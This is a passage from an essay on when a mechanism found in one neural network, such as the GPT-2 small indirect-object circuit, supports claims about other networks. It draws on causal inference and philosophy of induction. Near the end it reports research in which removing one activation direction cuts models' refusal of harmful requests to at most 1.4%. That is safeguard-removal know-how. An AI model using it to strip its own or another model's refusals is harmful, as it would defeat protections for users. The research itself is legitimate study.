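# When a mechanism found in one neural network licenses claims about other networks

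## What is found in one network and what is claimed about others

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their behaviour. Researchers record the numbers inside a network as it runs, change some of them, and observe what happens to the output. They hope to describe a mechanism: the parts involved, what each part does, and how the parts are organised to produce the behaviour. Such a description usually comes from a single network, but much of the interest in it lies in what it might show about other networks. When it justifies claims about them is partly an empirical question and partly an old, disputed one in the philosophy of science about how much a single case can support.

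### Networks, recipes and instances

A neural network is a large calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps so that the network's outputs score better on some objective. For a language model, the objective is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large amount of text. Developers design this process but not the mechanisms it produces, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases developers do not understand those mechanisms either.

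Most of today's language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each position in the text the network keeps a running list of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the running list after layer $\ell$. The first addition comes from the layer's attention heads, components that move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The second comes from a block that transforms the information at each position separately. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can take out what one head contributes and see what difference that makes.

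The architecture, data, objective and training procedure make up a training recipe. Following the same recipe twice gives different networks, because training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. A number called the seed fixes those choices. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance, $m_{A,\theta,D}$, by an architecture $A$, a set of starting parameters $\theta$ and a dataset $D$. Changing any of them gives a different instance. Trott allows for further items in the definition, and data order looks like an obvious candidate. The definition is useful mainly because everyday names often don't distinguish an instance from a kind of network. People who download "GPT-2 small", a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, get one instance from one training run, although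 the name sounds like a kind of network.

### What a circuit claim says

A reader who sees "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" expects the next word to be "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect-object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave", and set out to explain how GPT-2 small does it. They generated 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects, and the network scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

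Their explanation is a circuit, a set of connected components that they say carries out the task. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and the circuit contains 26 of them in seven classes. Three of these classes form its main path. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and detect that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to both occurrences of "John". The name mover heads then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

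So a circuit claim combines several claims. One is about location, for instance that head 9.9 is a name mover. Another is about what the heads do, with some copying names and others suppressing them. A third is about which heads feed into which others. Any of these might hold in a second network without the others.

The evidence comes from interventions, in which the researcher changes an internal value while the network runs. One intervention, ablation, removes a component's contribution. Setting the component's output to zero is a crude way to do this, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the usual one. Wang and colleagues instead replaced each output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The average keeps what those sentences share, such as the fact that a name belongs in a certain position, and removes what varies,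 such as which name it is. When they ablated every head outside the circuit in this way, the gap in score between the right name and the wrong one was 87% of its usual size.

A more selective method is to swap activations, the internal values that the network computes for a particular input, between two prompts. The researcher runs the network on the John and Mary sentence and again on a version with three random names, which has no right answer. The researcher then repeats the first run, but replaces one head's output with its output from the second. If the preference for "Mary" falls sharply, the task depends on information that the head was carrying. Wang and colleagues used a refined version, path patching, in which the swapped value travels only along chosen routes, such as from one head straight to the output. This let them find the heads that act on the answer directly, then the heads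 that feed those, and so on backwards through the network.

### Four reaches of a claim

Suppose the account of GPT-2 small is right about the sentences that Wang and colleagues tested. Someone who repeats it could still mean any of these:

- GPT-2 small uses the same circuit on sentences nobody has tried.
- Another network from the same recipe, with a different seed, would contain the circuit too.
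- So would a larger or smaller network of the same family, or a later version of this one after more training.
- So would networks from other recipes, which other people built and trained on other data.

Even the claim about new sentences goes beyond the experiments. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, that an ablation establishes only that removing the circuit changes behaviour on the evaluated prompts, and that any further claim needs its own argument. Wang and colleagues did test some other prompts. Since the circuit works by detecting the repeated name, they added a sentence that repeated the other name as well ("Mary had a good day"). GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, against 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John instead. They had used their account of the circuit to make a correct prediction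 about inputs outside the original set, which counts in its favour. But the account was incomplete, because on these inputs the S-inhibition heads also responded to the second "Mary", a pattern absent from the sentences used in the original analysis.

Later evidence is less encouraging. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports tests on 32 variants of four tasks, where a variant might add a third person or change the syntax. A circuit found on one variant accounted for the behaviour on another variant of the same task in fewer than half of the pairs. The figure for indirect-object identification alone could be quite different, because that task supplied only seven of the variants, while entity binding supplied 17 and so probably most of the pairs. Still, the result is a reason not to speak of "the" mechanism for a task based on one set of templates.

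A finding about specific components of one network may need rewording before anyone can test it on another seed. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a researcher who finds two "noun phrase heads" in Pythia-14m, a small open language model with six layers of four heads, and reports that they are heads 1 and 2 of layer 4. Nobody should expect retraining to put them in the same two places, since the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. If anything carries over, it must be less specific, perhaps that a couple of heads somewhere in the network do this job. The researcher therefore has to restate the finding before testing it on a second seed, but a loose enough restatement will be true of almost any network. Most published circuits have not been tested this way. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on training dynamics, observe that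 when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they typically do not know whether it exists in another seed, in the next size up, or at earlier steps of the same training run.

A larger network in the same family has a different architecture, so strictly speaking it comes from a different recipe. It is still worth separating from unrelated networks, because members of a family tend to share their data and most of their design. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium and again found a small set of heads that acted directly on the answer. Not all of those heads attended to the two names, which Wang and colleagues took as a sign of more complex behaviour than that of the name movers in GPT-2 small. Later versions of a network matter because developers keep training or fine-tuning most deployed language models, whereas most research examines a network only at the end of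 its initial training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* addresses this gap by following circuits across 300 billion tokens of training in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

A mechanism found throughout one model family may not be found in others. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examines a simple task, comparing two numbers, in transformers of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Models in Alibaba's Qwen family had a highly consistent circuit across sizes, but models from other families did the task in a qualitatively different way. Anyone who generalised from the Qwen models alone would have been wrong, even though several networks agreed.

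The four reaches are not strictly ordered, either. For example, a mechanism could appear in every model family on one sentence template and fail in all of them on another.

### Few networks, and two kinds of research

According to Sharkey and colleagues, the vast majority of work on the internals of neural networks has studied just three model families: convolutional networks for images, text models based on BERT (an early transformer from Google), and text models based on GPT. How far the findings extend beyond these is, in their words, "a somewhat open question". They also distinguish between transferring methods and transferring findings. As an example of the first, they cite techniques that researchers developed on transformers and then applied to some state space models, a rival architecture. But a method that works on a second network may reveal a different mechanism there, so its success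 is not evidence that the earlier finding transfers.

Researchers still use GPT-2 small. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) again pairs it with indirect-object identification, for sensible reasons: the network gets some prompts right and some wrong, the answer is a single token and so easy to score, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there are earlier findings to compare with. These reasons make the experiment convenient, but they aren't evidence that GPT-2 small is typical, and there is some reason to doubt that it is. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, covers GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) and three larger models of up to 8 billion, and cautions that GPT-2 small may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from networks that are larger and have seen more data.

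Adding more of the available models would not make the set representative. Trott points out that existing models were built because of particular research or commercial interests, and nobody chose them to cover the space of possible models. For example, Biderman and colleagues note that the training data developers have released or described is often at least 90% English, yet papers commonly present their findings as being about language models in general.

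How much it matters whether a finding applies to other networks depends on what the research is for. Trott borrows psychology's distinction between idiographic research, which describes an individual case, and nomothetic research, which seeks general truths. An auditor deciding whether one particular system is safe to use is doing idiographic work and can ignore every other network. A list of attention head numbers may be a perfectly good result for that auditor, but it is nearly useless to someone who wants to know how transformers handle names.

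Finding circuits common to many networks has been among interpretability's stated aims from early on. Trott points to this aim in answer to the suggestion that the field is idiographic, concerned only with individual cases, and so need not worry about generalisation. There is also a practical reason to want general findings. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, observe that many studies used only toy or small models. If the findings are general, they carry over to large models that nobody has examined. If not, researchers must study each network and each task separately. Barez and colleagues say that even a complete mechanistic understanding of one model may fail to generalise to others. Much of the field seems to experiment on particular networks while seeking general laws, and the disagreement is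 about the step from one to the other.

There are roughly four views on how to get from a finding in one network to a claim about others. The first is that a single case can support a general claim if the researcher understands it well enough and has the right background knowledge about the class it belongs to. Wang and colleagues lean this way when they compare their work to biologists' use of model organisms. The second relies on the universality hypothesis, which holds that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits, so a finding in one is already evidence about the rest. The third, more cautious view treats a mechanism found in one network as a hypothesis about the next, to be checked there before anyone relies on it. The fourth is that a general claim needs evidence from a sample of training runs, because the same training process could have produced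 many different models.

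## What experiments on a single network can establish about that network

All four views start from a finding about one network, so it matters how secure such a finding can be. Researchers can run the same neural network twice, which they cannot do with a case in medicine or social policy. The doubt that studying one case can ever show what caused what, even in that case, comes mainly from those two fields.

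### The sceptical view and Cartwright's reply

Suppose a patient takes a drug and recovers. If "the drug caused the recovery" means that the patient would not have recovered without it, the evidence has to show what would have happened to this patient, on this occasion, without the drug. Nobody can observe that, because the patient took it. Researchers usually give the drug to some patients, withhold it from others who are otherwise alike, and compare the two groups instead. A sceptic concludes that a single case may suggest a causal claim but cannot support one.

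The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2015), in *Single Case Causes*, rejects this. She points out that a cause need not make a difference to whether its effect occurs, because a second cause might have produced the same effect without it. She also thinks we sometimes do have good evidence about what would have happened, for instance from a well-established law.

Her other reply is that randomised trials, which the sceptics trust most, themselves support causal claims about individuals. *How to Learn about Causes in the Single Case* (2022), a later chapter by Cartwright, sets out the reasoning. Write the outcome for individual $i$ as

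$$O(i) = \alpha(i)\,T(i) + W(i)$$

where $T(i)$ is the treatment (zero for anyone who does not get it), $\alpha(i)$ is how much the treatment does for that individual, and $W(i)$ stands for all the other causes. In an ideal trial, the difference between the average outcomes of the two groups equals the average of $\alpha(i)$. If that average is not zero, then $\alpha(i)$ is not zero for at least one person, and the treatment affected that person. The trial does not reveal who it was. Cartwright calls this anonymous evidence, and contrasts it with individualised evidence, which concerns an identified case.

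People rely on individualised evidence all the time. Juries do, and so did the investigators who blamed the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on a failed seal. Cartwright sorts such evidence into types, using an imaginary case in which she swallows poison, takes an emetic, vomits and stays well. Several facts could support her belief that the emetic saved her:

- Elimination of alternatives: few people survive this poison untreated, and she took no antidote.
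- Support factors: she took the emetic before her body had absorbed much of the poison.
- Intermediate steps: she vomited.
- Symptoms of the cause at work: there was a lot of poison in the vomit.
- Character of the effect: the timing and degree of her recovery fitted the amount of poison left in her.

She later adds evidence that each intermediate step produced the next one, which is stronger than evidence that the steps merely occurred.

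Why do these facts count as evidence? Cartwright assumes that what happens to an individual follows causal equations that hold for that individual. One of the equations in her example is

$$h \equiv (s \wedge m) \vee (s \wedge \psi) \vee \Omega$$

where $h$ is her actual state of health afterwards, $s$ means that she absorbed little poison, $m$ that she took the emetic, $\psi$ that something else made her vomit violently, and $\Omega$ that she reached this state of health in some other way. The emetic caused her recovery if $h$, $s$ and $m$ all hold. Each type of evidence bears on the value of some term in the equations. Ruling out $\psi$ and $\Omega$ leaves only $s \wedge m$, so eliminating the alternatives settles the matter if one can really do it. Vomiting alone doesn't settle it, because something else might have caused the vomiting. At no point does she need to observe herself without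 the emetic.

She needs to know the equations, at least roughly, and Cartwright admits that this may be the weak point. Her catalogue doesn't help if we have no idea how such a cause would produce such an effect.

Social scientists face a related problem in process tracing, which explains one historical outcome by following the chain of events that led to it. In *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, Yafeng Wang (2026) discusses Bakke's study of the Second Chechen War, which found that foreign insurgents arrived, schools and training camps followed, and fighters then turned to radical tactics such as suicide bombing. Rosa Runhardt objects that this shows only that the events occurred. To show that one led to the next, she would look at similar conflicts without foreign insurgents. Wang's answer, which he calls partial, is that different causes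 tend to produce outcomes that differ in their details. Given some background assumptions, a researcher can check which cause better fits the details of the outcome.

### Running the same case twice

A researcher who only records a network's activations is in the position Runhardt describes. The recordings show that one head was active before another, but not that the first affected the second. However, the researcher can run the network again.

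In *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), Asiaee writes a small network as a chain of three equations. The first computes some internal values from the input, the second computes more from those, and the third computes the output. There is no randomness inside the network, so a given input and a given intervention always produce the same output. (A chatbot's replies vary because the software uses the network's scores to pick each token at random, and researchers can fix that choice too.) A researcher can therefore make the comparison that is impossible with the patient, by running the network on a prompt and then running it again on the same prompt with a single internal value changed. Any difference in the output is due to that change.

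Anyone with a network's weights also has all of its equations, but Cartwright's difficulty about knowing the equations still arises for claims about mechanisms. The network's equations relate millions or billions of numbers, and none of them has a term for a name or a grammatical subject. When Wang, Variengien and colleagues say that certain heads in GPT-2 small copy names, they are in effect proposing a second, much shorter set of equations and claiming that it describes the same computation. That claim can't be read off the weights, so it needs evidence, and Cartwright's types of evidence apply to it quite well. One can check whether information about the repeated name reaches the end of the sentence (an intermediate step), or whether the network still gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one when everything outside the circuit is ablated (eliminating alternatives).

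### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about a network into the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three rungs of causal claim. They illustrate the rungs with a language model that refuses harmful requests.

The lowest rung consists of associations. If a researcher can predict from some activations whether the model will refuse, then those activations contain information about refusal, though the model may not use it. The second rung consists of interventions, such as replacing those activations and finding that the model refuses more or less often on the prompts tested. The third consists of counterfactuals, which concern one particular occasion, such as what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a prompt on which someone had got it to comply. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one, and Joshi and colleagues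 hold that counterfactual claims remain "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision".

Some researchers argue that swapping activations carries out only the second of the three steps a counterfactual requires. The first step is to work out from what happened which background conditions were in force, the second is to change the one thing in question, and the third is to compute the result with the background conditions unchanged. The first and third steps require a structural model, they argue, and swapping activations does not provide one.

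This seems too pessimistic about individual components. In a deterministic network, the background conditions are the input and the weights, and the researcher has both. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) treats simple feed-forward networks this way and carries out all three steps for individual observations by changing the input and passing it through the unchanged network. Similarly, to find out what GPT-2 small would have answered to a certain prompt if head 9.9 had output zeros, a researcher can run the model on that prompt with the head's output set to zero. The average effect of an intervention over many prompts resembles Cartwright's anonymous evidence because it doesn't show which prompts were affected, but here the researcher can check each one.

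Joshi and colleagues' view is much more plausible for counterfactuals about concepts, which include most of the interesting ones. "Had the model not recognised this request as harmful, it would have answered" doesn't specify a change to any particular number. Many internal changes might count as not recognising the harm, and they might lead to different outputs. To choose among them, a researcher needs examples in which harmfulness varies while features such as topic and tone stay the same, which looks like the controlled supervision they have in mind.

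Researchers must also choose what to hold fixed. When they remove one head's contribution, later heads receive different inputs and may behave differently. Researchers can allow this change or hold the later heads' behavior fixed. Either choice gives a definite answer, but the two answers can differ.

### When other parts compensate

When researchers ablate attention heads, later components can make up for part of the loss. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the amount of this self-repair varies from input to input. An ablation that changes nothing therefore doesn't show that the head was unused, since the head may have produced the answer on the ordinary run and been replaced by another component only after the ablation. Cartwright raised this kind of case against defining causes by what would have happened without them.

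Ablation can also mislead in the other direction. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region disrupted the birds' song at once, while permanently destroying it caused only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing had upset regions downstream, so the immediate effect was a poor guide to what the silenced region did. A large effect shows that a component is causally relevant, but several accounts of its role may predict the same effect. To tell them apart, Hu and colleagues suggest stating the operation the component supposedly performs, then deriving where the effect should appear and which later quantities should or should not change. This is close to Cartwright's "character of the effect".

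Combined interventions can reveal a backup. When neuroscientists briefly silenced a motor-planning area on one side of a mouse's brain, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced the area on both sides, activity did not recover before the mouse's preparation period ended. Evidently, either side could maintain the plan and restore the other, which silencing one side could not have shown. The same approach works on attention heads, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small make 10,296 pairs.

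### Several explanations for the same results

Redundancy also lets different explanations pass the same test. Suppose either of two heads can produce the right answer alone. One researcher keeps the first head, ablates everything else, finds that the behaviour survives, and reports that head as the circuit. Another does the same with the second head. Both circuits reproduce the behaviour, and neither can be made smaller.

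*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a general account of this problem. An explanation $e$ should predict how the network would respond to various interventions, so one can measure its average error:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

Here $q$ is a question, such as what the output would be if a certain head were ablated, and $\mu$ determines how often each question comes up. The network's actual answer is $q(\mathfrak{C})$, the answer the explanation predicts is $S_e(q)$, and $D$ is the size of the error. If exactly one of the explanations under consideration has the lowest error, the evidence identifies it. If several tie, a researcher should report all of them. Asking fewer questions never helps, but asking more can break a tie. In the two-head example, also asking what happens when each head is ablated alone and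 when both are ablated would break the tie in favour of a third explanation, that the heads are redundant.

In practice, several explanations often fit a network equally well. According to *The Dead Salmons*, exhaustive studies of toy models found many incompatible circuits even after selecting for both accuracy and small size. Some interpretability methods also find explanations in networks with random weights, where there is no trained mechanism to find. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. They found regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. A similar check for interpretability is to apply the same method to randomised copies of the network. With 20 copies, a result that beats them all has a p-value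 of 1/21, just under the usual 5% threshold. This guards against finding mechanisms where there are none, but it can't decide between two explanations that both fit the trained network.

Researchers often write as though these problems did not arise. Joshi and colleagues looked at 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of them to be stronger than the method supports. Some papers, for example, report that a model "encodes" something when researchers have shown only that they can predict it from the activations. The figure is rough because language models did the classifying, mostly by mapping verbs onto rungs, so it measures wording and doesn't show that half the findings are wrong. It also mixes two problems, because Joshi and colleagues treat the phrase "the circuit" as a counterfactual claim, when its main fault is to imply that there is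 only one circuit. They say elsewhere that uniqueness is not a matter of rungs.

### What it costs to certify a claim

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of certification, which addresses how much evidence a particular claim needs when many explanations may fit. A certificate is a rule for when a researcher may stop experimenting and assert a claim. It has error level $\alpha$ if the chance of ever asserting a false claim is at most $\alpha$, whatever the true mechanism is and however long the experiment runs.

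The cost depends on how hard it is to tell the network's actual mechanism, $\theta$, from the mechanisms that would make the claim false. He and colleagues define the information distance as

$$D^*(\theta) = \max_{w}\; \inf_{\theta'} \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\right)$$

Each $a$ is a kind of experiment, and $w_a$ is the share of trials spent on it. The KL term measures how strongly, on average, one result of that experiment favours the true mechanism $\theta$ over a rival $\theta'$. The formula takes the rival that is hardest to rule out, and then the division of trials that best rules it out.

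If $D^*$ is zero, some rival is indistinguishable from the truth (or rivals come arbitrarily close to being so), and no number of trials will help. He and colleagues construct two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs follow the same pattern for every input at a chosen delay. Experiments on inputs and outputs at that delay can never separate them, but recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. If $D^*$ is above zero, a certificate that is sure to succeed needs on average at least

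$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. For $\alpha = 0.05$ the numerator is about 3.

The circuit experiments swap activations between two prompts that call for different answers, at a chosen set of heads and only at the last token. An intervention succeeds if the network switches to the other prompt's answer, and a set "suffices" if its interventions succeed more often than some threshold, say 90% of the time. At that threshold, certifying that a set suffices requires at least about 290 interventions if the best set succeeds 94% of the time, about 1,260 at 92%, and about 5,230 at 91%. Halving the gap between the success rate and the threshold roughly quadruples this lower bound, and actual certificates require several times the bound.

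A researcher can establish that some set of $k$ heads suffices by finding one set that works, but establishing that no smaller set suffices requires ruling out every smaller set. In a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, certifying that some set of three heads suffices for recalling a country's capital took 100 interventions, ruling out all the single heads took 800, and ruling out all the pairs took 114,148.

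That is only about two interventions per pair, because most pairs fail immediately. A pair that worked at least 90% of the time would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time. But He and colleagues stopped at pairs. The model's 336 heads make 56,280 pairs and about 6.3 million triples, so each increase in group size requires far more interventions.

The experiments tested the theory on seven language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters and three tasks. Each claim that some set of at most $k$ heads suffices was recorded before testing began, along with a predicted range for the number of interventions needed to certify it. The experiments certified 220 of these 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each, and 89% of these counts fell within the predicted range. They also certified all 118 tested claims that no single head, or no pair, suffices. In six of the 16 combinations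 of model and task, the two kinds of claim together established the exact size of the smallest sufficient set.

He and colleagues chose the 223 claims because a pilot study suggested that they were true, so 220 out of 223 is not an estimate of how often published circuit claims are true. The counts also leave out the pilot and the search for promising sets, which together took about 8 million interventions, against 340,000 for the 220 certificates. The result does show that once someone has found a good candidate, testing it can be reliable and take fairly few interventions. The ordinary practice of measuring success on a batch of prompts and reading off the answer is less reliable. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method endorsed it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

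He and colleagues also used 120 to 200 interventions in five models to certify that there is at least one direction whose removal from the activations leaves the model refusing fewer than 10% of harmful requests. Refusal rates fell from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. This is strong evidence on the second rung of Pearl's ladder, but it doesn't show whether removing another direction would have the same effect, or what the model uses this direction for.

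Even an exact answer about circuit size depends on how a circuit is defined. For indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small, He and colleagues found that three heads suffice at the 90% threshold, though not at 95%, whereas the circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues described has 26. The results are compatible because replacing the outputs of the three heads is enough to switch the answer, while the 26 are meant to carry out the whole task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had already labelled all three as S-inhibition heads, so two rather different methods give consistent evidence about where the information travels.

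So the sceptic is wrong about networks, at least for claims about particular components. Researchers can find out what a given change does on a given prompt, and they can show that a set of attention heads is enough to produce a behaviour across prompts of a given kind. It is harder to establish what those heads compute, and harder still to show that no other account would fit as well, because that depends on which alternatives someone has thought to test. Cartwright also warns that however well a study establishes a cause in one case, that might, for all the study shows, be the only case where the cause works that way. Arguing that it works the same way elsewhere requires premises from outside the study.

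## The view that one well-understood case can support a general claim

Chemists rely on such premises so routinely that they rarely state them. In *A System of Logic* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill observed that when a chemist announces the properties of a newly discovered substance, other chemists take them to hold for every sample. They might want to repeat the experiment, but only because they doubt that the chemist did it properly. Once they trust the result, a single instance is enough. By contrast, every crow on record was black, yet Mill thought this would not outweigh the word of one trustworthy witness who had caught a grey crow in an unexplored region.

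Mill wrote that whoever can explain why one instance sometimes suffices for a general conclusion, while thousands sometimes fall short, "has solved the problem of induction". His own answer compares two beliefs that Europeans had long held, that all swans are white and that everyone's head is above their shoulders. Reports of black swans were credible, but Pliny the Roman naturalist's reports of men with heads beneath their shoulders were not, because people know from experience that animals vary more in colour than in the general structure of their bodies. How much a few instances show about a class therefore depends on what people have already learned about classes of that sort. Mill adds in a footnote that the uniformity an induction relies on need not extend beyond the class, so conclusions about magnets would stand even if wind and weather were a matter of pure chance.

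### Bismuth and wax

The philosopher of science John Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, answers Mill's question with a pair of inferences:

- Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do.

The inferences about bismuth and wax have the same form, but only the one about bismuth is good. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which are not. Norton argues that restricting the general rule to uniform classes doesn't rescue it, because without mentioning facts about bismuth and wax, nobody can say what "uniform" means except that the rule works for those classes.

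Norton concludes that every inductive inference is justified by some fact about its subject matter, and that such facts hold only in particular domains. He calls the fact behind an inference its material postulate, though "warranting fact" is a plainer name. This answers Mill directly, because the chemist's inference is justified by a warranting fact that the observer of crows lacks, regardless of sample size.

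A warranting fact supports generalising about some properties but not others. Samples of bismuth share a melting point but not a shape. Norton's later book, *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), uses the example of Marie Curie, who made a claim about the crystals of all radium chloride when she had only tiny amounts of it. Her warrant was the crystallographic principle that all specimens of a chemical form the same sort of crystal. The bare pattern "some are, so all are" gives no reason to generalise about crystal structure rather than other properties. Warranting facts can also have exceptions. Some chemicals form more than one type of crystal, and sulphur has several forms with different melting points.

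Norton thinks an inference can be warranted even if the scientist making it does not know what warrants it. If so, researchers who generalise from GPT-2 small might be entitled to do so without being able to explain why. But their readers can only decide whether to believe them if someone identifies the fact that warrants the generalisation.

Once someone has identified the fact that a generalisation depends on, they can investigate it. Norton describes this as moving the risk from the rule of inference to the fact. How reliable it is to generalise from one case has no sensible answer, but whether samples of an element share a melting point is an ordinary question for chemists. Similarly, researchers can ask whether networks trained with a certain recipe tend to keep track of names in the same way.

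The same reasoning applies to large samples. According to *The Material Theory of Induction*, any evidential force gained by repeating an experiment comes from background facts about the case. Ten candles from one factory, for example, are poor evidence about beeswax. Norton's theory therefore implies that neither one network nor ten can support a general claim until someone says what the networks share with the rest of the class.

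### When one case settles all the others

A stricter version of the idea comes from early work on artificial intelligence. Davies and Russell (1987), in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, wanted a program to draw analogies only when they were justified. In their example, Bob and John own the same model of 1982 Ford Mustang, in equally good condition. If John's car is worth $3,500, Bob's probably is too, but the fact that John's car is red is no reason to think Bob's is. The cars are equally similar in both inferences, so the amount of similarity can't explain why only the first is justified.

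Davies and Russell looked for background knowledge that meets two requirements. It must be strong enough to guarantee the conclusion, and weak enough that someone still needs to look at the first car. "All such Mustangs are worth $3,500" is too strong, because anyone who knew it could ignore John's car altogether. Their solution, for a property $P$ that defines the class and a property $Q$ that one wants to project, is

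$$\big(\forall x\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x)\big) \;\lor\; \big(\forall x\; P(x) \Rightarrow \neg Q(x)\big)$$

Davies and Russell say that $P$ *determines* $Q$ when either everything with $P$ has $Q$ or nothing with $P$ does. It is possible to know this without knowing which is true. A single case of $P$ then rules out one of the two possibilities, and the conclusion about every other case follows by deduction. *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance* (Davies 1988) gives the example that either all cars leaving San Francisco by the Golden Gate Bridge pay a toll or none do. Someone who believes this needs to watch only one car to learn whether they all pay.

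For a circuit, $P$ might be "came from this training recipe" and $Q$ "contains this circuit". If the recipe determines the circuit, one network is enough to show that every network with $P$ has $Q$. The scope of this rule and its chance of being true depend on how $P$ is defined. If $P$ includes the seed, the rule is almost certainly true, since the same recipe and seed give the same weights when the arithmetic is done in the same way, but it covers only copies of the network already studied. Without the seed, the rule covers every retraining and may well be false. If $P$ is "is a transformer trained on English text", the rule covers far more networks and is even less likely to hold.

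Davies and Russell list some determinations that people commonly rely on, including that structure determines function. They also list the reverse, that function determines structure, but mark it as weaker. Anyone who argues that a second network must contain the same circuit because it does the same task relies on this weaker determination.

One complaint in *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* is that determination rules make analogical reasoning purely deductive. Norton's theory accommodates such arguments as a limiting case, in which the scientist takes no new risk because they already took it when they accepted the warranting fact. On this account, a generalisation from one network that relies on a determination rule is exactly as safe as the rule.

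### One patient and the normal mind

Cognitive neuropsychologists, who study people with brain damage to find out how undamaged minds work, have argued for decades about whether one case is enough. In *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems*, Caramazza (1986) argued for studying single patients. Because no two patients have quite the same damage, the researcher first works back from one patient's pattern of lost and preserved abilities to the system that the patient had before the damage, and then concludes that other people have that system too.

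Generalizing from one patient to everyone else requires what Caramazza called the universality assumption. Bartolomeo, Seidel Malkinson and de Vito (2017), in *Botallo's error, or the quandaries of the universality assumption*, quote a later statement by Caramazza and Max Coltheart that neurologically intact people do not differ qualitatively in the architecture of the system they use for a given cognitive domain. This is close to a determination rule. Being a neurologically intact human determines the architecture, and the patient provides evidence of which architecture it is. Caramazza and Coltheart add that neither cognitive neuropsychology nor cognitive psychology is possible without the assumption, but even if they are right, that isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

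Bartolomeo and colleagues warn against treating one patient as conclusive, though they do not reject single-case studies. Their title refers to Leonardo Botallo, a surgeon who in 1564 described a channel leading from near the right auricle of the heart to the left one. He reported it in calves, pigs and dogs, and in a smaller form in humans. It was probably one of two fetal structures that normally disappear before adulthood. Botallo had seen a real channel, but he mistook an abnormal survival for part of normal adult anatomy. Examining the same hearts more closely would not have corrected this mistake. A researcher could make the same mistake with a circuit that a network has at one stage of training and later loses.

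Bartolomeo and colleagues describe another case that is harder to classify. Most people who try to mark the middle of a horizontal line put the mark slightly too far left. In one study, larger leftward errors went with a larger bundle of nerve fibres between the frontal and parietal regions of the right hemisphere. Three participants erred to the right, and their bundle was larger on the left. A critic of universality can say that these three have a different architecture, while a defender can say that they have the same architecture in mirror image, much as a circuit may still be present after retraining even though its heads have changed places. Describing the architecture more coarsely makes it easier to defend the assumption that it is shared, but the conclusions this assumption supports are then less detailed.

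A single case can refute a claim that something is impossible, even without a further fact to justify generalizing from that case. In *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy*, the neuropsychologist Elkhonon Goldberg discusses patients who have lost one ability and kept another. One such patient refutes the claim that the two abilities are inseparable, but does not show that they are separable in everyone, or even in most people. Similarly, the circuit in GPT-2 small refutes the claim that no language model could contain a describable procedure for picking out the indirect object. Goldberg notes that such a proof matters only if people had believed the thing impossible.

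### How much the assumption contributes

A small calculation shows how much of the conclusion comes from the case and how much from the assumption. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share $\theta$ of the networks in some class contain a certain mechanism. Before looking at any of them, the researcher describes their uncertainty about $\theta$ with a Beta$(a, a)$ distribution, which covers the interval from 0 to 1 and is symmetric around 1/2. The researcher therefore initially gives a randomly chosen network a 50% chance of containing the mechanism, whatever $a$ is.

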